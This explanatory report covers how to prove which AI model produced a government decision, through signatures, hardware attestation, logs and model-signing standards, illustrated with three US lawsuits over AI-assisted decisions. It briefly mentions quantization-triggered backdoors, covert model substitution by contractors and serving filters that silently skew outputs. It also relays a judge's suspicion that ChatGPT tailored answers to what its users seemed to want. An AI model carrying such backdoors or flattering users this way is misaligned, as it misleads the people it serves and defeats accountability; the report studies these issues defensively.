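# Proving which AI model produced a government decision: signatures, hardware attestation, logs and the law of evidence

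## What has to be proved about an automated decision

Public bodies use artificial intelligence models to decide cases, or to advise the officials who decide them, on questions such as who gets a benefit or whose tax return should be examined. When someone appeals, a court or an auditor may have to establish, months or years later, which model produced the output, what information it was given, and whether the text on file matches what it produced. The methods come from cryptography, secure processor design and the law of evidence, and a proof in one of these fields is often only a first step in another.

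In a hypothetical case, a woman with a spinal injury applies for a disability benefit. On 3 March the agency runs her claim through a language model, and on 4 March an official signs a letter refusing it. She appeals. In November the agency sends the tribunal her file, which contains the claim form, two medical reports, the letter and a one-page printout. The printout has the words "Model version 2.3. Recommendation: refuse", with a date and time. Her lawyer asks how anyone knows that the printout is accurate.

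### Weights and run settings

The label "version 2.3" is ambiguous because engineers use the word "parameters" for two different things. A model's parameters can be its weights, the learned numbers, often billions of them, that make up the trained model and are stored in files. The word can also mean the settings of a single run, which are more safely called "run settings". These are everything that shapes one output apart from the weights and the claim itself. They include the prompt template (the standing instructions that surround each claim), the documents that a search step adds, the sampling temperature (how much chance enters the choice of each word), the random seed, the numerical precision, any add-on adapters and the software version.

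Run settings can matter as much as weights. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, gives a short proof that outputs alone cannot show whether a result comes from the model or from the software around it. Suppose the weights give "refuse" a probability of 0.3 and "grant" 0.7. A filter in the serving software multiplies the probability of "refuse" by 2 and that of "grant" by 4/7. The service now recommends refusal six times in ten, as would an unfiltered model whose weights gave "refuse" a probability of 0.6. In general, adding log(Q/P) to each word's score turns the model's own probabilities, P, into any target Q that uses only words the model could itself produce. The paper is conceptual, and Camargo does not claim that any large provider runs such a filter. But the woman's lawyer could accept that the approved weights ran and still ask whether the system that advised on her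 claim was the one the agency had tested.

### Five questions about one refusal

The single line on the printout rolls together five questions:

1. Which weights did the agency approve?
2. Did those weights run on this claim?
3. Which input and which run settings went with them?
4. Is the stored output unaltered?
5. Is the file complete, and did the official use this output?

An agency may be able to answer one of these questions but not the next. For example, the minutes of a January meeting that approved version 2.3, with a fingerprint of the weights file attached, would identify the approved file but not establish what the server loaded on 3 March. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) draws the same distinction for AI systems that act through software tools: a configuration can show what a system could do, but only a record of the run shows what it did. Older benefit software,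 which ran on hand-written rules, could also depart from the law it was meant to apply, so reading the law would not have revealed what the software was doing. According to University of Michigan IHPI's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, coders put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's public benefits system in the mid-2000s, and pregnant women lost out on Medicaid, the public health insurance, as a result.

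Proof that the right weights ran on 3 March does not establish what input they received. A clerk may have left out the second medical report. The prompt template may have included an instruction to count missing evidence against the claimant, and somebody may have rewritten that template in June without changing the version number.

A full account of the input does not protect the output either, because somebody could have edited the printout in October, when the appeal came in. *AuditWeave* (2026), a design for an evidence log, separates the question of what evidence informed a decision from the question of whether the record of it is intact. Re-execution, running the recorded model again on the recorded input, can help to expose an edit, but only if the agency also kept the run settings. If the model chooses words partly at random, a second run can give a different answer even when nobody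 has edited the record.

Even if nobody has altered the printout, the official may have run the claim three times and kept only the run that recommended refusal. Everything on the printout would be true, but the other two runs would be missing. Auditors have long distinguished occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (the record holds every event). Zhao applies this distinction to AI logs, where no field can reveal an event that nobody recorded.

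Proving whether the official used the output is harder still. She may have made up her mind before the printout arrived, or she may have signed whatever the model recommended without opening the medical reports. Both possibilities matter legally. Brandes (2026) recounts in *Record Sufficiency* that a court in the United States judges an agency on the grounds it gave when it acted and distrusts reasons that turn up afterwards. For England, he cites the legal scholar Cobbe, who suggests that officials named as responsible for a decision may need to be given a way to prove that they did more than rubber-stamp the machine's answer. Records can show that the official opened a document, and perhaps for how long, but not what she understood, which Zhao lists among the things that no set of logs will settle.

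### A model in the building and a model behind an interface

An agency's ability to prove which model it used depends largely on where the weights are. If the agency holds them on its own servers, its staff can fingerprint the files, keep a copy and give that copy to the tribunal's expert. If it sends the claim over the internet to a vendor's interface, it gets back some text and a model name, and has only the vendor's assurance that the name is correct. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, point out that users of an opaque interface cannot verify which model they are getting, and that a difference in quality may be hard to notice by hand.

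As of spring 2026, vendors' products offered little help in proving which model produced a decision. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed vendor documentation dated 22 May 2026 for services that run models inside protected hardware that outsiders can check. Anthropic and OpenAI documented no such service. Google and Amazon offered the protected hardware to their cloud customers, but did not expose it at the interface of Vertex AI and Bedrock, their services for calling ready-made models. Ansari attributes this gap to the vendors' product decisions, since the technology is already in production.

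An agency in this position can keep its own copy of what it sent and what came back, as evidence of the input and of any later edits, but it has little evidence about the weights. Balan and colleagues describe a partial remedy called a cryptographic commitment, in which the vendor publishes a value that fixes its weights without revealing them and can later open the commitment to a regulator.

### The tools

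A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard procedure computes from data. With the common SHA-256 procedure, it is 256 bits long, whether the data is one word or a weights file of several hundred gigabytes. Changing a single bit of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. A hash in the January minute would therefore identify the weights file far more precisely than the label "version 2.3" does. However, *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes hardware security standards, points out that a software hash becomes meaningful only once it is tied to something real, such as an audit.

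A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular private key approved particular data. The signer keeps that key secret and hands out a matching public key. Signing software computes a hash of the data and combines it with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check the result. *Digital Signatures*, a web page from the US standards institute NIST, lists two assurances: the claimed signatory signed the information, and nobody modified it afterwards. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) adds that the recipient can use the signature as evidence before a third party, and that the system's security depends on keeping the private key secret. If the agency's server had signed the printout on 3 March, an edit made in October would be detectable. The signature would not show which model produced the printout, because the server would also have signed a different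 model's output.

The agency's own software puts the date on the printout, and Brandes observes that such a date is a statement in the record like any other. To get a trusted timestamp, the agency sends only a hash of the printout to an outside service, which adds the time and signs the two together. The signature shows that the text existed by that time. This would remove any suspicion that somebody composed it for the appeal, but it would not show that a model wrote it.

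A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a part of a processor that isolates a program and its memory from the operator, who runs the model and controls the computers. Unlike ordinary security, a TEE keeps out the administrator as well as strangers, which makes it interesting as a source of evidence. AI models do most of their arithmetic on separate accelerator chips, so the protection has to extend to those chips and to the path between them and the main processor. Trusted Computing Group reports that newer accelerators support this, but warns that a malicious operator may still infer or influence what happens inside through side channels, which are small leaks in timing and similar signals.

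Remote attestation lets an outsider learn what is running in a TEE. The hardware uses a key it holds to sign a statement containing a measurement, which is the hash of the software and data loaded there. A verifier compares the measurement with a reference value, the hash that somebody approved beforehand. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, is the source of this vocabulary and was published by the body that maintains the internet's technical standards. In its scheme, the agency's server would be the attester, the tribunal's expert would be the verifier, and the tribunal would be the relying party, which acts on the expert's result. The document also distinguishes trustworthiness, a quality of a system, from trust, a choice somebody makes about the system.

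Attestation covers the model's weights only if the designers build it to do so. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes one design, in which the attested software contains the expected hashes of the model files. At startup, a loader compares the downloaded weights, the tokenizer (which cuts text into the units a model processes) and the configuration with those hashes, and the model loads only after this check. An agency with such a service could link the weights in memory on 3 March to those it approved in January, but it would need further evidence to link them to a particular claimant's printout.

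A transparency log is an append-only public record built so that outsiders can detect deletion or alteration. If an agency entered the hash of each model it approved, it could not later swap one entry for another unnoticed. According to the Trusted Computing Group, a log does not guarantee that anyone inspected the software, but it stops an operator from secretly deploying a malicious build. Private logs offer less protection. *PerceptFence* (2026) describes a privacy filter for AI assistants that can see a user's screen. The filter's log entries are linked by hash so that a check detects any change to an entry or to the order, but according to the paper, the same check accepts an empty log or one with its end cut off.

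### Who might defeat the evidence

How useful these tools are depends on who had a reason to defeat them and what that person controlled. Four suspects account for most of the possibilities.

The most likely case is an agency that is careless but means no harm. Staff overwrite the old weights with version 2.4, or lose a month of logs in a storage migration. Requiring a complete form does not solve the problem. Brandes took three made-up decision records, produced 164 variants with one defect each, and ran them through the automatic format check for a record standard he had written. The check caught all 51 variants that lacked a required section and none of the other 113. It also passed a record whose claim, rule and route of challenge were blank. Brandes planted the defects, so the counts don't measure how often real agencies make such mistakes, but they do show that a record can pass a format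 check and still be defective.

An official who edits a file is a different problem, because she is allowed to open it. Brandes reports that some of the 100 professionals surveyed for *Accountability Capture* (2025) described colleagues falsifying records or adjusting their timing or content. A signature exposes an edit made after signing, but not a falsehood the official wrote before signing with her own key. As Brandes explains, any procedure that reads only the record must give the same answer for a true record and for a false one of the same form. Detecting the lie requires evidence from outside the record, such as a second record made by a party the official does not control.

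A contractor may have a simpler motive, which is to save money. Large models are expensive to run, and a firm that has promised version 2.3 can cut its costs by running a smaller or compressed model instead. This is called model substitution. The contractor operates the machines and probably holds the signing key too, so its signature proves only that it vouches for the output. TEEs and attestation matter most when the contractor is the suspect. Ansari rates twenty technical controls on deployed models against different adversaries, including a deployer who lies about which model is running, and finds none adequate when the deployer has the resources of a state. Few benefit offices have such resources, though a national government that runs its own data centres might.

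The last suspect is an intruder, who may alter the weights or the run settings, or steal a private key. Stealing the key damages the evidence more, because the thief can then sign new records that pass every check. A public log helps if someone at the agency reads it and notices an entry the agency never made.

### Proof of origin and the merits

Even if the agency answers all five questions to the tribunal's satisfaction, it has proved only where the recommendation came from, not that the refusal was right, fair or lawful. The model may be bad at assessing spinal injuries, or the first medical report may be mistaken, and a correctly attested system will still reproduce the error. Camargo concedes that his own proposal for attesting run settings has this limit, since attestation can establish that a policy ran but leaves open whether the law permits it.

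Lawfulness can also depend on matters that no technical record covers, in which case even a perfect log of which version ran is no defence. In May 2018 a judge in Arkansas ordered the state's Department of Human Services to stop using an algorithm that set hours of home care for disabled people. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018) reports that the ban was to last until the department had properly adopted a rule governing the algorithm's use.

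Good evidence of origin is useful even when the decision is wrong. Brandes argues that a true and adequate record of a bad decision lets a reviewer find the mistake. If the woman's file proves that the model never received her second medical report, she has a ground of appeal.

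## Three American lawsuits over outputs that could not be checked

In three American lawsuits, the people who challenged a decision started with less than the claimant in the hypothetical case, who had a printout to ask about. When the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds scholarship, was sued over cancelled grants, the government's first court file contained no sign that a chatbot had helped choose which grants to cancel. The Army tried to keep AI-written reports on rival bids out of its file on a $449 million contract. Houston's teachers received their computer-generated scores, but neither they nor the school district could recompute them.

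### The administrative record

When someone challenges a US federal agency's decision, the court does not usually hear the matter afresh. The judge reviews the administrative record, which is the material the agency had when it decided, and considers whether that material supports the agency's reasons. The U.S. Court of Federal Claims, which hears disputes over federal contracts, calls its version of this procedure an "expedited trial on the record" in *Noblis Msd, LLC v. United States*. Its judges make their findings of fact from the same record. Arguments over whether machine output is admissible, which are common in ordinary trials, therefore matter less in these cases than what the agency put in the record.

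The agency itself assembles that file. Courts presume that officials have done their duty properly unless somebody shows otherwise, and they extend this "presumption of regularity" to the record. In a case brought by the firm CAN Softtech, the Court of Federal Claims said that the government's record is presumed complete and that a challenger who believes something is missing must offer "clear evidence" of the gap. The ruling is quoted by OrangeSlices AI, a news site for government contractors. The court also distinguished between completing the record, with material the agency had but left out, and supplementing it with evidence from elsewhere.

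Anyone who suspects that a model contributed to the decision therefore needs evidence to obtain the documents, which are usually the only evidence. Defense One's *Did AI blow a $450M Army contract decision?* mentions an allegation by the contractor Salient CRGT that part of the Defense Department had used AI instead of employees to evaluate bids. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional watchdog that hears many contract protests, dismissed the allegation in January 2026. David Timm, a lawyer quoted in the same article, expects such claims to remain hard to prove as long as agencies do not disclose their use of AI.

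### The cancelled humanities grants

In early April 2025, more than 1,400 holders of grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities received cancellation letters bearing the name of the agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald. The grants were worth over $100 million. Scholarly associations, an authors' organisation and individual grantees sued. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, Judge Colleen McMahon (2026) described how the government had chosen which grants to cancel.

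The Endowment's staff first rated grants awarded since January 2021 as low, medium, high or "N/A" according to their connection with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and other subjects that the president had ordered agencies to stop funding. Two staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), an office created in 2025 to cut spending, then took over. One of them, Justin Fox, went back to the grants marked "N/A" to find more to cancel. He gave ChatGPT each grant's short description from a spreadsheet, asked "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and told it to begin with yes or no and answer in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI and admitted that he was unsure what definition ChatGPT applied. Neither he nor his colleague Nate Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

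Some of the answers were strange. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry had lobbied American cities to change their building codes, and supported this with a one-sentence summary and the tag "#DEI". It also answered yes for a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs. Fox merged ChatGPT's answers with the staff's ratings to produce the final lists. ChatGPT was one of several filters, along with the staff's review, Fox's keyword searches and a general presumption against grants from the previous administration.

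The government first gave the court a file of 27 documents, which contained none of this. In December 2025 McMahon ruled that they were not the "whole record", which includes everything the decision-makers considered, directly or indirectly. The documents did not show how the grants were selected, who had applied the criteria or what information they had reviewed. She ordered the government to add the missing material and allowed the plaintiffs to gather evidence themselves. About 3,700 more documents followed, and ChatGPT appeared in the case for the first time. McMahon concluded that the government had not searched in good faith and that the court had been misled about whether the first record was complete.

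McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs without a trial on 7 May 2026 and permanently barred the government from enforcing the cancellations, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. She found that the cancellations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them.

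The government argued that the exchange with ChatGPT had merely provided context and had not tainted the final decisions. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) quotes the court's answer that DOGE selected the tool, wrote the prompt, set the criterion and then adopted the answers as its reasons, so the classifications were "the Government's own for constitutional purposes". On this reasoning, an agency gains nothing by proving that a model wrote an offending sentence, because the agency is still responsible for having adopted it.

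By the time of the judgment, the plaintiffs had the question, the grant descriptions and the answers. The parties disputed whether the file was complete and who had really made the decision. The result did not depend on which version of ChatGPT had run or on whether somebody had later edited the spreadsheet. If OpenAI had signed every ChatGPT answer, the signatures would have authenticated text that nobody seriously doubted. They would not have put the spreadsheet among the first 27 documents, because an agency can leave out a signed document just as easily.

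The cancellation letters raise a different signing problem. DOGE staff typed "/s/ Michael McDonald" at the end of them, and they went out from email addresses outside the agency's official channels. If the agency had used digital signatures and McDonald alone had held his private key, DOGE would have needed his cooperation to produce letters that verified as his. But McMahon found that he had permitted the use of his name, so he might also have permitted the use of his key. The better evidence of who decided was an email of 1 April, in which McDonald objected to some of the cancellations and then told Fox, "it's your decision". McDonald also testified that he had not known about ChatGPT, so even a valid signature from him would not have shown whether he had assessed its answers.

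McMahon thought it would be unsurprising if ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that its users wanted reasons to cancel grants, and had supplied them. She left this as a suspicion, which better technical records could have helped to test. The answer depends partly on whether Fox started a new conversation for each description or entered them all in one, where the earlier questions and answers would have become part of the input. A complete record of each run would have shown which he did. An expert could then have run the same descriptions with a neutral question and compared the answers, if the same version of the model was still available. McMahon did not need this experiment, because the wording of the question and the government's adoption of the answers were enough.

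### The Army's reports on rival bids

The hard part of TRAX International's case against the Army was connecting an AI report to the decision to award the contract to another bidder. The Army wanted a contractor to support weapons testing at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico and received three bids. TRAX bid about $420.0 million and Southwest Range Services, which already held the contract, bid $449.4 million, according to GAO's *TRAX International Corporation* (2026). Both bids received the top overall rating for technical capability. The official who chose the winner considered Southwest Range's bid better by enough to justify paying $29.4 million more, citing its larger number of "strengths" and a "weakness" in TRAX's plan for continuing operations.

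The Army later conceded that the weakness was a mistake, but GAO denied TRAX's protest on 14 May 2026 because it found that the error had not damaged the company's chances. TRAX took the case to the Court of Federal Claims, where it called the weakness a "classic AI hallucination" with invented references to its proposal. According to the complaint, as described in Federal News Network's *Lawsuit over Army’s use of AI in contract award could increase transparency* (2026), the Army said that the official who made the final choice did not use AI, but it "refused to say" whether the evaluation board did. The board's use of AI was important because TRAX maintained that the official had simply adopted the board's findings.

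The government's account changed during the lawsuit. According to the National Law Review, an Army analyst had been testing an AI platform called FAST TRACK for use in future contract competitions, and had generated evaluations of all three real bids. The government first said that the board had seen only one of these reports and had found it unusable. It later disclosed in further declarations that the reports on TRAX and Southwest Range had also gone to the contracting officer and two members of the board.

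The Army argued that the reports did not belong in the administrative record because nobody had used them to make the decision. The court rejected this argument in an opinion publicly reissued on 22 September 2026. It held that the record must contain what the decision-makers considered, whether or not they relied on it. An evaluator who reads a report and thinks it worthless has still considered it. The reports addressed the merits of the actual bids, and the court thought the analyst had probably produced them during the evaluation. The whole board had met to view one report. The other two had reached the contracting officer and two board members, which the court found sufficient.

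Once the reports were produced in the lawsuit, the court could compare them with the Army's evaluation of the third bidder. It found several passages in the evaluation that matched the AI report almost sentence for sentence. The matches were hard to reconcile with the claim that the output had been useless. They also counted against the government's claim that the analyst had run the reports only after the board had finished.

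The matching text did not help TRAX much, however, because it concerned a different company's bid. The overlap in the evaluations of TRAX and Southwest Range was minimal, and TRAX could not show that the AI reports had caused any error in the findings it challenged. Some of the board's conclusions were similar to the software's, but that may happen when the same proposal is evaluated twice independently. National Law Review's *The AI Paper Trail* quotes the court's view that "more is needed" to establish improper reliance. The court also refused to give the Army's findings less deference merely because AI might have contributed to them.

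To win on this ground, TRAX apparently had to show that a finding was wrong, that the software caused the error and that the error affected the award. The weakness was an admitted mistake, but TRAX had nothing that tied it to FAST TRACK. In August a lawyer, Ira Rushing, had told Federal News Network that agencies would now have to prove that a human had meaningfully reviewed whatever AI produced. The September ruling demanded less of agencies, since it left TRAX to show that the AI had done harm.

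A protester may do better by challenging an inadequate explanation than by trying to prove that AI caused an error. National Law Review points out that procurement rules require the official who selects a contractor to exercise independent judgment and document the decision, and suggests that a protester might succeed where the record doesn't explain how the evaluators reached their ratings. In *Eleit Technology v. United States*, decided in January 2026, the Court of Federal Claims blocked an Army order on similar grounds, finding the Army's technical evaluation too poorly explained to permit effective review (Perry, 2026, *COFC Reminds Army to Sufficiently Document its Technical Evaluation*).

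TRAX needed to know whether and when a model had run on the bids, who had seen the output and whether the board had copied from it. It did not need to know which weights FAST TRACK had used. A signed report with a trusted timestamp would have helped with the timing. Near-identical text alone does not show which document came first, since an analyst could in principle have given the board's finished evaluation to the software. A timestamp earlier than the board's completion date would have ruled that out for that report. A later timestamp would have been weaker evidence, because someone could have had the report stamped weeks after the software produced it.

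The board's use of the text is harder to record. A signature covers a particular file, so it does not cover a sentence that an evaluator copies into another document. A missing signature on the evaluation would not prove that a person wrote it. The board could have kept every draft and marked the passages that came from FAST TRACK, but that record would have depended on the evaluators' honesty.

Signatures would also not have revealed that the Army was withholding reports. TRAX would have needed a list of runs outside the Army's control, such as one kept by the platform's supplier, to compare with the government's first account. Even that list could omit runs, and it would not show who had later received a report by email. The court learned about the distribution from the government's declarations, and on 5 October 2026 it issued a separate order seeking more information about them.

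### The Houston teachers' scores

From 2011 to 2015 the Houston Independent School District rated many of its teachers with the Educational Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS), a statistical model owned by the software company SAS. EVAAS is older and simpler than a language model, but the dispute over checking its output applies to both. The teachers' union and nine teachers sued the district, and the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas described the system in detail in its 2017 opinion, *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*.

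SAS compared the growth in test scores of a teacher's students with the statewide average for the same grade or course. It then divided the result by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, to get an index. A teacher with an index of 2 or more was "well above" the expected level, and one with an index below −2 was "well below" it. If the standard error is 2, a result of −3.98 gives an index of −1.99, while −4.02 gives −2.01 and a worse rating. The teachers' expert saw no meaningful difference between two such teachers.

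For several years the student-performance component made up half of a teacher's appraisal, and the district set a goal of retaining no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective. The district insisted that nobody lost a job on the score alone, but Judge Stephen Smith found that the evidence indicated otherwise.

SAS treated its code and method as trade secrets and did not disclose them to the teachers or the district. The district did not audit the scores it received, and it conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own scores. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them either, although he had much more access to the code than any teacher would have had. Each score also depended on data for other teachers' students, so a teacher who wanted to verify her own score would have needed the data behind all of them. If the district corrected one teacher's data, it would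 have to pay SAS to run the whole analysis again, and everyone else's scores might change.

Smith called a score accurate if SAS had calculated it correctly by its own method, from the right data, with properly tested and maintained software. Whether a correct score was useful for judging teaching was a separate issue. In terms of the five questions, he was asking whether the declared calculation had run, and on what input.

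The legal argument rested on the Fourteenth Amendment, which bars a state from taking a person's property, including a secure job, without due process. A teacher facing dismissal had to be told the reasons in enough detail to show any error in them. The teachers relied on *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration*, a 1982 appeal court decision about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. The laboratory had described its methods, and the controllers had been able to cross-examine its director, but the urine samples no longer existed. The appeal court held that the controllers were entitled to test the samples for themselves. Smith agreed that the same principle applied to the teachers' scores, and thought their case was stronger in one respect, because drug tests are routine and widely accepted while value-added scoring was new and contested.

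The district argued that due process did not entitle the teachers to put SAS out of business by exposing its secrets. Smith agreed, but held that the district could not violate its employees' rights to protect those secrets. If the method had to stay secret, the remedy was to stop using it for such decisions. The district also argued that the Constitution did not require teachers to be able to replicate a score to the last decimal point. Smith replied that the district calculated scores to two decimal places, and an error of one hundredth of a point could change a rating.

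The ruling was narrower than its language might suggest. Smith refused to dismiss the procedural claim before trial, but he rejected the arguments that the scores were irrational, unconstitutionally vague or a denial of equal protection. The law allows governments to use imprecise measures, and one of the teachers' own experts had conceded some correlation between the scores and effectiveness as measured by test results. The parties settled in October 2017, before trial. Education Week (2017) noted that the district, like its teachers, could not see how SAS calculated the scores. The American Federation of Teachers, the national union, said the settlement ended dismissals over value-added scores in practice, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard. That is the winning side's interpretation, and the district had already dropped its contract with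 SAS in 2016.

A signature from SAS on each score would not have helped, because the teachers were contesting the calculation behind it. Remote attestation would have come closer, since it could have tied each score to a particular program and set of data. But SAS would have had to supply the reference value, and a teacher cannot tell from the hash of a secret program whether the program contains a bug. If a clerk had assigned the wrong students to her, the attestation would have covered the incorrect list without revealing the error.

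*Banks* required a chance to run the test again. For the teachers, that would have meant preserving the code and all the underlying test data and letting an independent expert recompute the scores, perhaps under a court order to keep SAS's method confidential. A zero-knowledge proof might one day offer another route, because it can show that a secret calculation followed its declared method without revealing the method. Even then, someone would have to check that the students' test scores were right.

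## Signing model files and signing outputs: OpenSSF Model Signing and C2PA

Two open standards let organisations sign evidence that a tribunal might want authenticated. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) covers the files that make up a model. C2PA, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, covers pictures, documents and other content, including a model's output. In the hypothetical benefit case, the agency could sign version 2.3 with OMS, and the printout and refusal letter with C2PA. Even if both signatures were valid, they would not give the woman's lawyer proof that the signed model had produced the signed output.

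### From a folder of files to one signature

OMS comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. A model usually arrives as a folder with several large weights files, a configuration file and a tokenizer, and the standard treats them as one unit. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), warns against signing each file separately, because the files' versions could stop matching. For example, somebody might combine January's weights with March's tokenizer, and all the files would still have valid signatures.

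Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, and CoSAI describe a procedure with five steps:

1. The signing tool computes a hash of each file in the folder. It can split a very large file and hash the pieces in parallel.
2. It lists every file's path and hash in a manifest, in a fixed format, so that the same files always give the same list. It can also compute a single root hash for the whole list.
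3. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key. One signature covers all the files.
4. The tool saves the manifest, the signature and the material needed to check them in a small separate file, which the publisher releases alongside the model. The model's own files stay as they were.
5. The recipient's tool checks the signature, hashes the files on the recipient's disk again and compares the results with the manifest. A single mismatch makes the check fail.

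If the agency had put the root hash in its January minute, the tribunal's expert could confirm in November that the archived files were the approved ones. She would still need to know when the agency had last checked the files on its server, because a check made only at download would miss a file that someone replaced later. OpenSSF recommends checking the signature each time the model is used, and CoSAI recommends checking it, ideally, just before the software loads the model into memory.

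She should also ask which files the check skipped. IBM tells users of its signed models to exclude some housekeeping files from verification. That is harmless, but an operator could use the same option to exclude a file that matters.

The format works for any folder. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* describes using it for the written instructions and scripts that an AI agent follows. An agency could sign its prompt template and other run settings the same way, and then show that nobody had rewritten the approved template in June.

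CoSAI describes a signature as tying a claim to an identity. The signer can claim that a model has a particular hash, was produced by a particular process, or achieved a particular test score. The signature will still verify if the score is false. CoSAI's remedy is for users to trust that signer less in future, but this does little to help someone whose government benefit has already stopped.

### Login identities and long-lived keys

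The expert also needs to know whose key made the signature, and OMS lets the publisher choose how to establish this. In the traditional method, the publisher keeps one private key for a long time and hands out a certificate, a signed statement linking the matching public key to the publisher's name. Google, which helped to build the signing software, says most developers would rather not manage such keys or replace them after a compromise.

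Sigstore, an OpenSSF project, lets a developer or an automated build system sign a model by logging in through a provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft, instead of keeping a long-lived key. Sigstore issues a certificate for that identity that lasts just long enough to sign one model, and records the signature and certificate in a public transparency log. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, anyone can still verify the signature after the certificate has expired, using proof that the log contains the entry. A tribunal sitting eight months after the decision could therefore still verify it.

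Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation for the signing tool, tells signers to monitor the public log for their own identity, because the log exposes misuse only if somebody reads it. An agency can run a private version of Sigstore instead, but it would then control the log as well as the model, so the log would be weaker evidence against the agency.

With Sigstore, the security of a signature depends on the login account and on Sigstore's software. In *No, not RSA-2048*, the security company Chainguard describes a flaw it found that let a thief turn one stolen login token into permanent signing access. Before the fix, a thief could get much the same lasting power to sign that Sigstore was meant to eliminate.

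A Sigstore identity may also not identify a person. IBM signs its models under an address that refers to a preview of the product rather than to an employee. The signature shows which account approved the files, but a court would need IBM's internal records to identify the person who approved them.

### Who signs models now

NVIDIA, the chip maker, has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog, a download site, since March 2025. It uses its own key and a public certificate. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* puts the signing step just before publication, so the signature would not reveal tampering between the end of training and signing, a period in which CoSAI warns that an insider could alter the model. The catalogue also offers signed copies of Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA's signature on such a copy shows that NVIDIA published it, but does not show that Meta has confirmed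 these are the weights it trained.

IBM uses Sigstore to sign all versions of its Granite 4.0 models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to its launch announcement. In its instructions, IBM still describes signing as an experimental feature that may change in incompatible ways. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop OMS, reported around the time of the specification's release that Google was building a prototype.

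These publishers account for a small share of the available models. Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, and many repositories offer little cryptographic assurance of where a model came from or who has modified it, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026). An agency that downloads an unsigned model can sign its own copy on arrival, which makes later changes to the files detectable but doesn't establish where they came from or whether they were modified earlier.

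The current specification listed in OpenSSF's *AI/ML Security Working Group* (2026) is version 1.0. The signing tool is numbered separately and reached version 1.1.1 in October 2025. Google described the tool's first full release as stable, but the package listing still labels the tool "alpha". OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026), a July podcast episode, discussed applying the standard to data sets and the workflows of AI agents as well as models. The episode featured Mihai Maruseac, who leads the OpenSSF group behind OMS.

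### What compression does to the hashes

Suppose the approved model has 8 billion weights, each stored as a 16-bit (two-byte) number. The weights take up about 16 gigabytes, which the publisher might split into four files. To save money, the agency's contractor quantizes the model, rounding each weight to one of 16 levels so that it fits in 4 bits. This reduces the total to about 4 gigabytes, plus a little extra for the scaling factors that the software needs to interpret the rounded numbers.

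Every weights file now has a different hash, and verification against the publisher's manifest fails. It would also fail if the contractor had installed another model altogether:

| Weights on the contractor's server | Approximate size | Match the signed manifest? |
|---|---|---|
| Approved model at 16 bits | 16 GB | Yes |
| Approved model with one weight changed | 16 GB | No |
| Approved model compressed to 4 bits | 4 GB | No |
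| Different 8-billion-weight model at 4 bits | 4 GB | No |

A hash does not measure how similar two files are, so the expert cannot tell a routine conversion from a substitution by comparing hashes. Even a routine conversion may matter to the claimant, because rounding can change the answer in a close case and the agency may have tested only the 16-bit version.

Under CoSAI's solution, whoever alters a model signs the result as a new model. The signature also has to cover a link to the original, or the expert will know only that the contractor approved a 4-gigabyte file, not which model it was made from. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a detailed record of the conversion, containing the hashes of the original and compressed weights, the method, a hash of the conversion software, and the size of the rounding errors in each layer of the model. An unusually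 large error in one layer might indicate tampering. Sharif works for a security vendor and submitted the proposal to the internet's standards body as an individual draft, which expired on 2 October 2026.

The contractor, who is the suspect, would probably sign this record. But an expert who had both sets of weights could recompute the errors herself. She could also repeat the conversion with the same software and settings and compare the hashes, if the software gives identical results every time. Sharif also cites research in which attackers built models that seemed harmless at full precision but misbehaved once compressed, with a success rate of 88.7 per cent. So even an accurately recorded conversion of an approved model could produce behaviour that the agency had never seen in its tests.

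If nobody signed the conversion, the expert could look for signs of common ancestry in the weights. Help Net Security describes a free tool from Cisco that compares the structure of two models and then, if necessary, their weights. One of its tests uses the geometric relationships between the numbers a model stores for each word or piece of a word, a pattern that survives further training. A match could help rule out an unrelated model, but not a copy of the approved model that the contractor had retrained to refuse more claims, because that copy would have the same ancestry.

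### A C2PA manifest on a decision letter

A C2PA manifest is also a signed record, but it describes a piece of content. It consists mainly of assertions, which are statements about the content, for example that a trained model generated it or that someone made it from certain source files. A hash ties the manifest to the content, and a certificate identifies the signer. Verification software checks whether the certificate's issuer is on a trust list of accepted issuers, much as a web browser does with website certificates.

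*Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva, 2026) reduces verification to checking that the hash matches the content and that the certificate leads back to a trusted issuer. Both checks can succeed even when the assertions are false.

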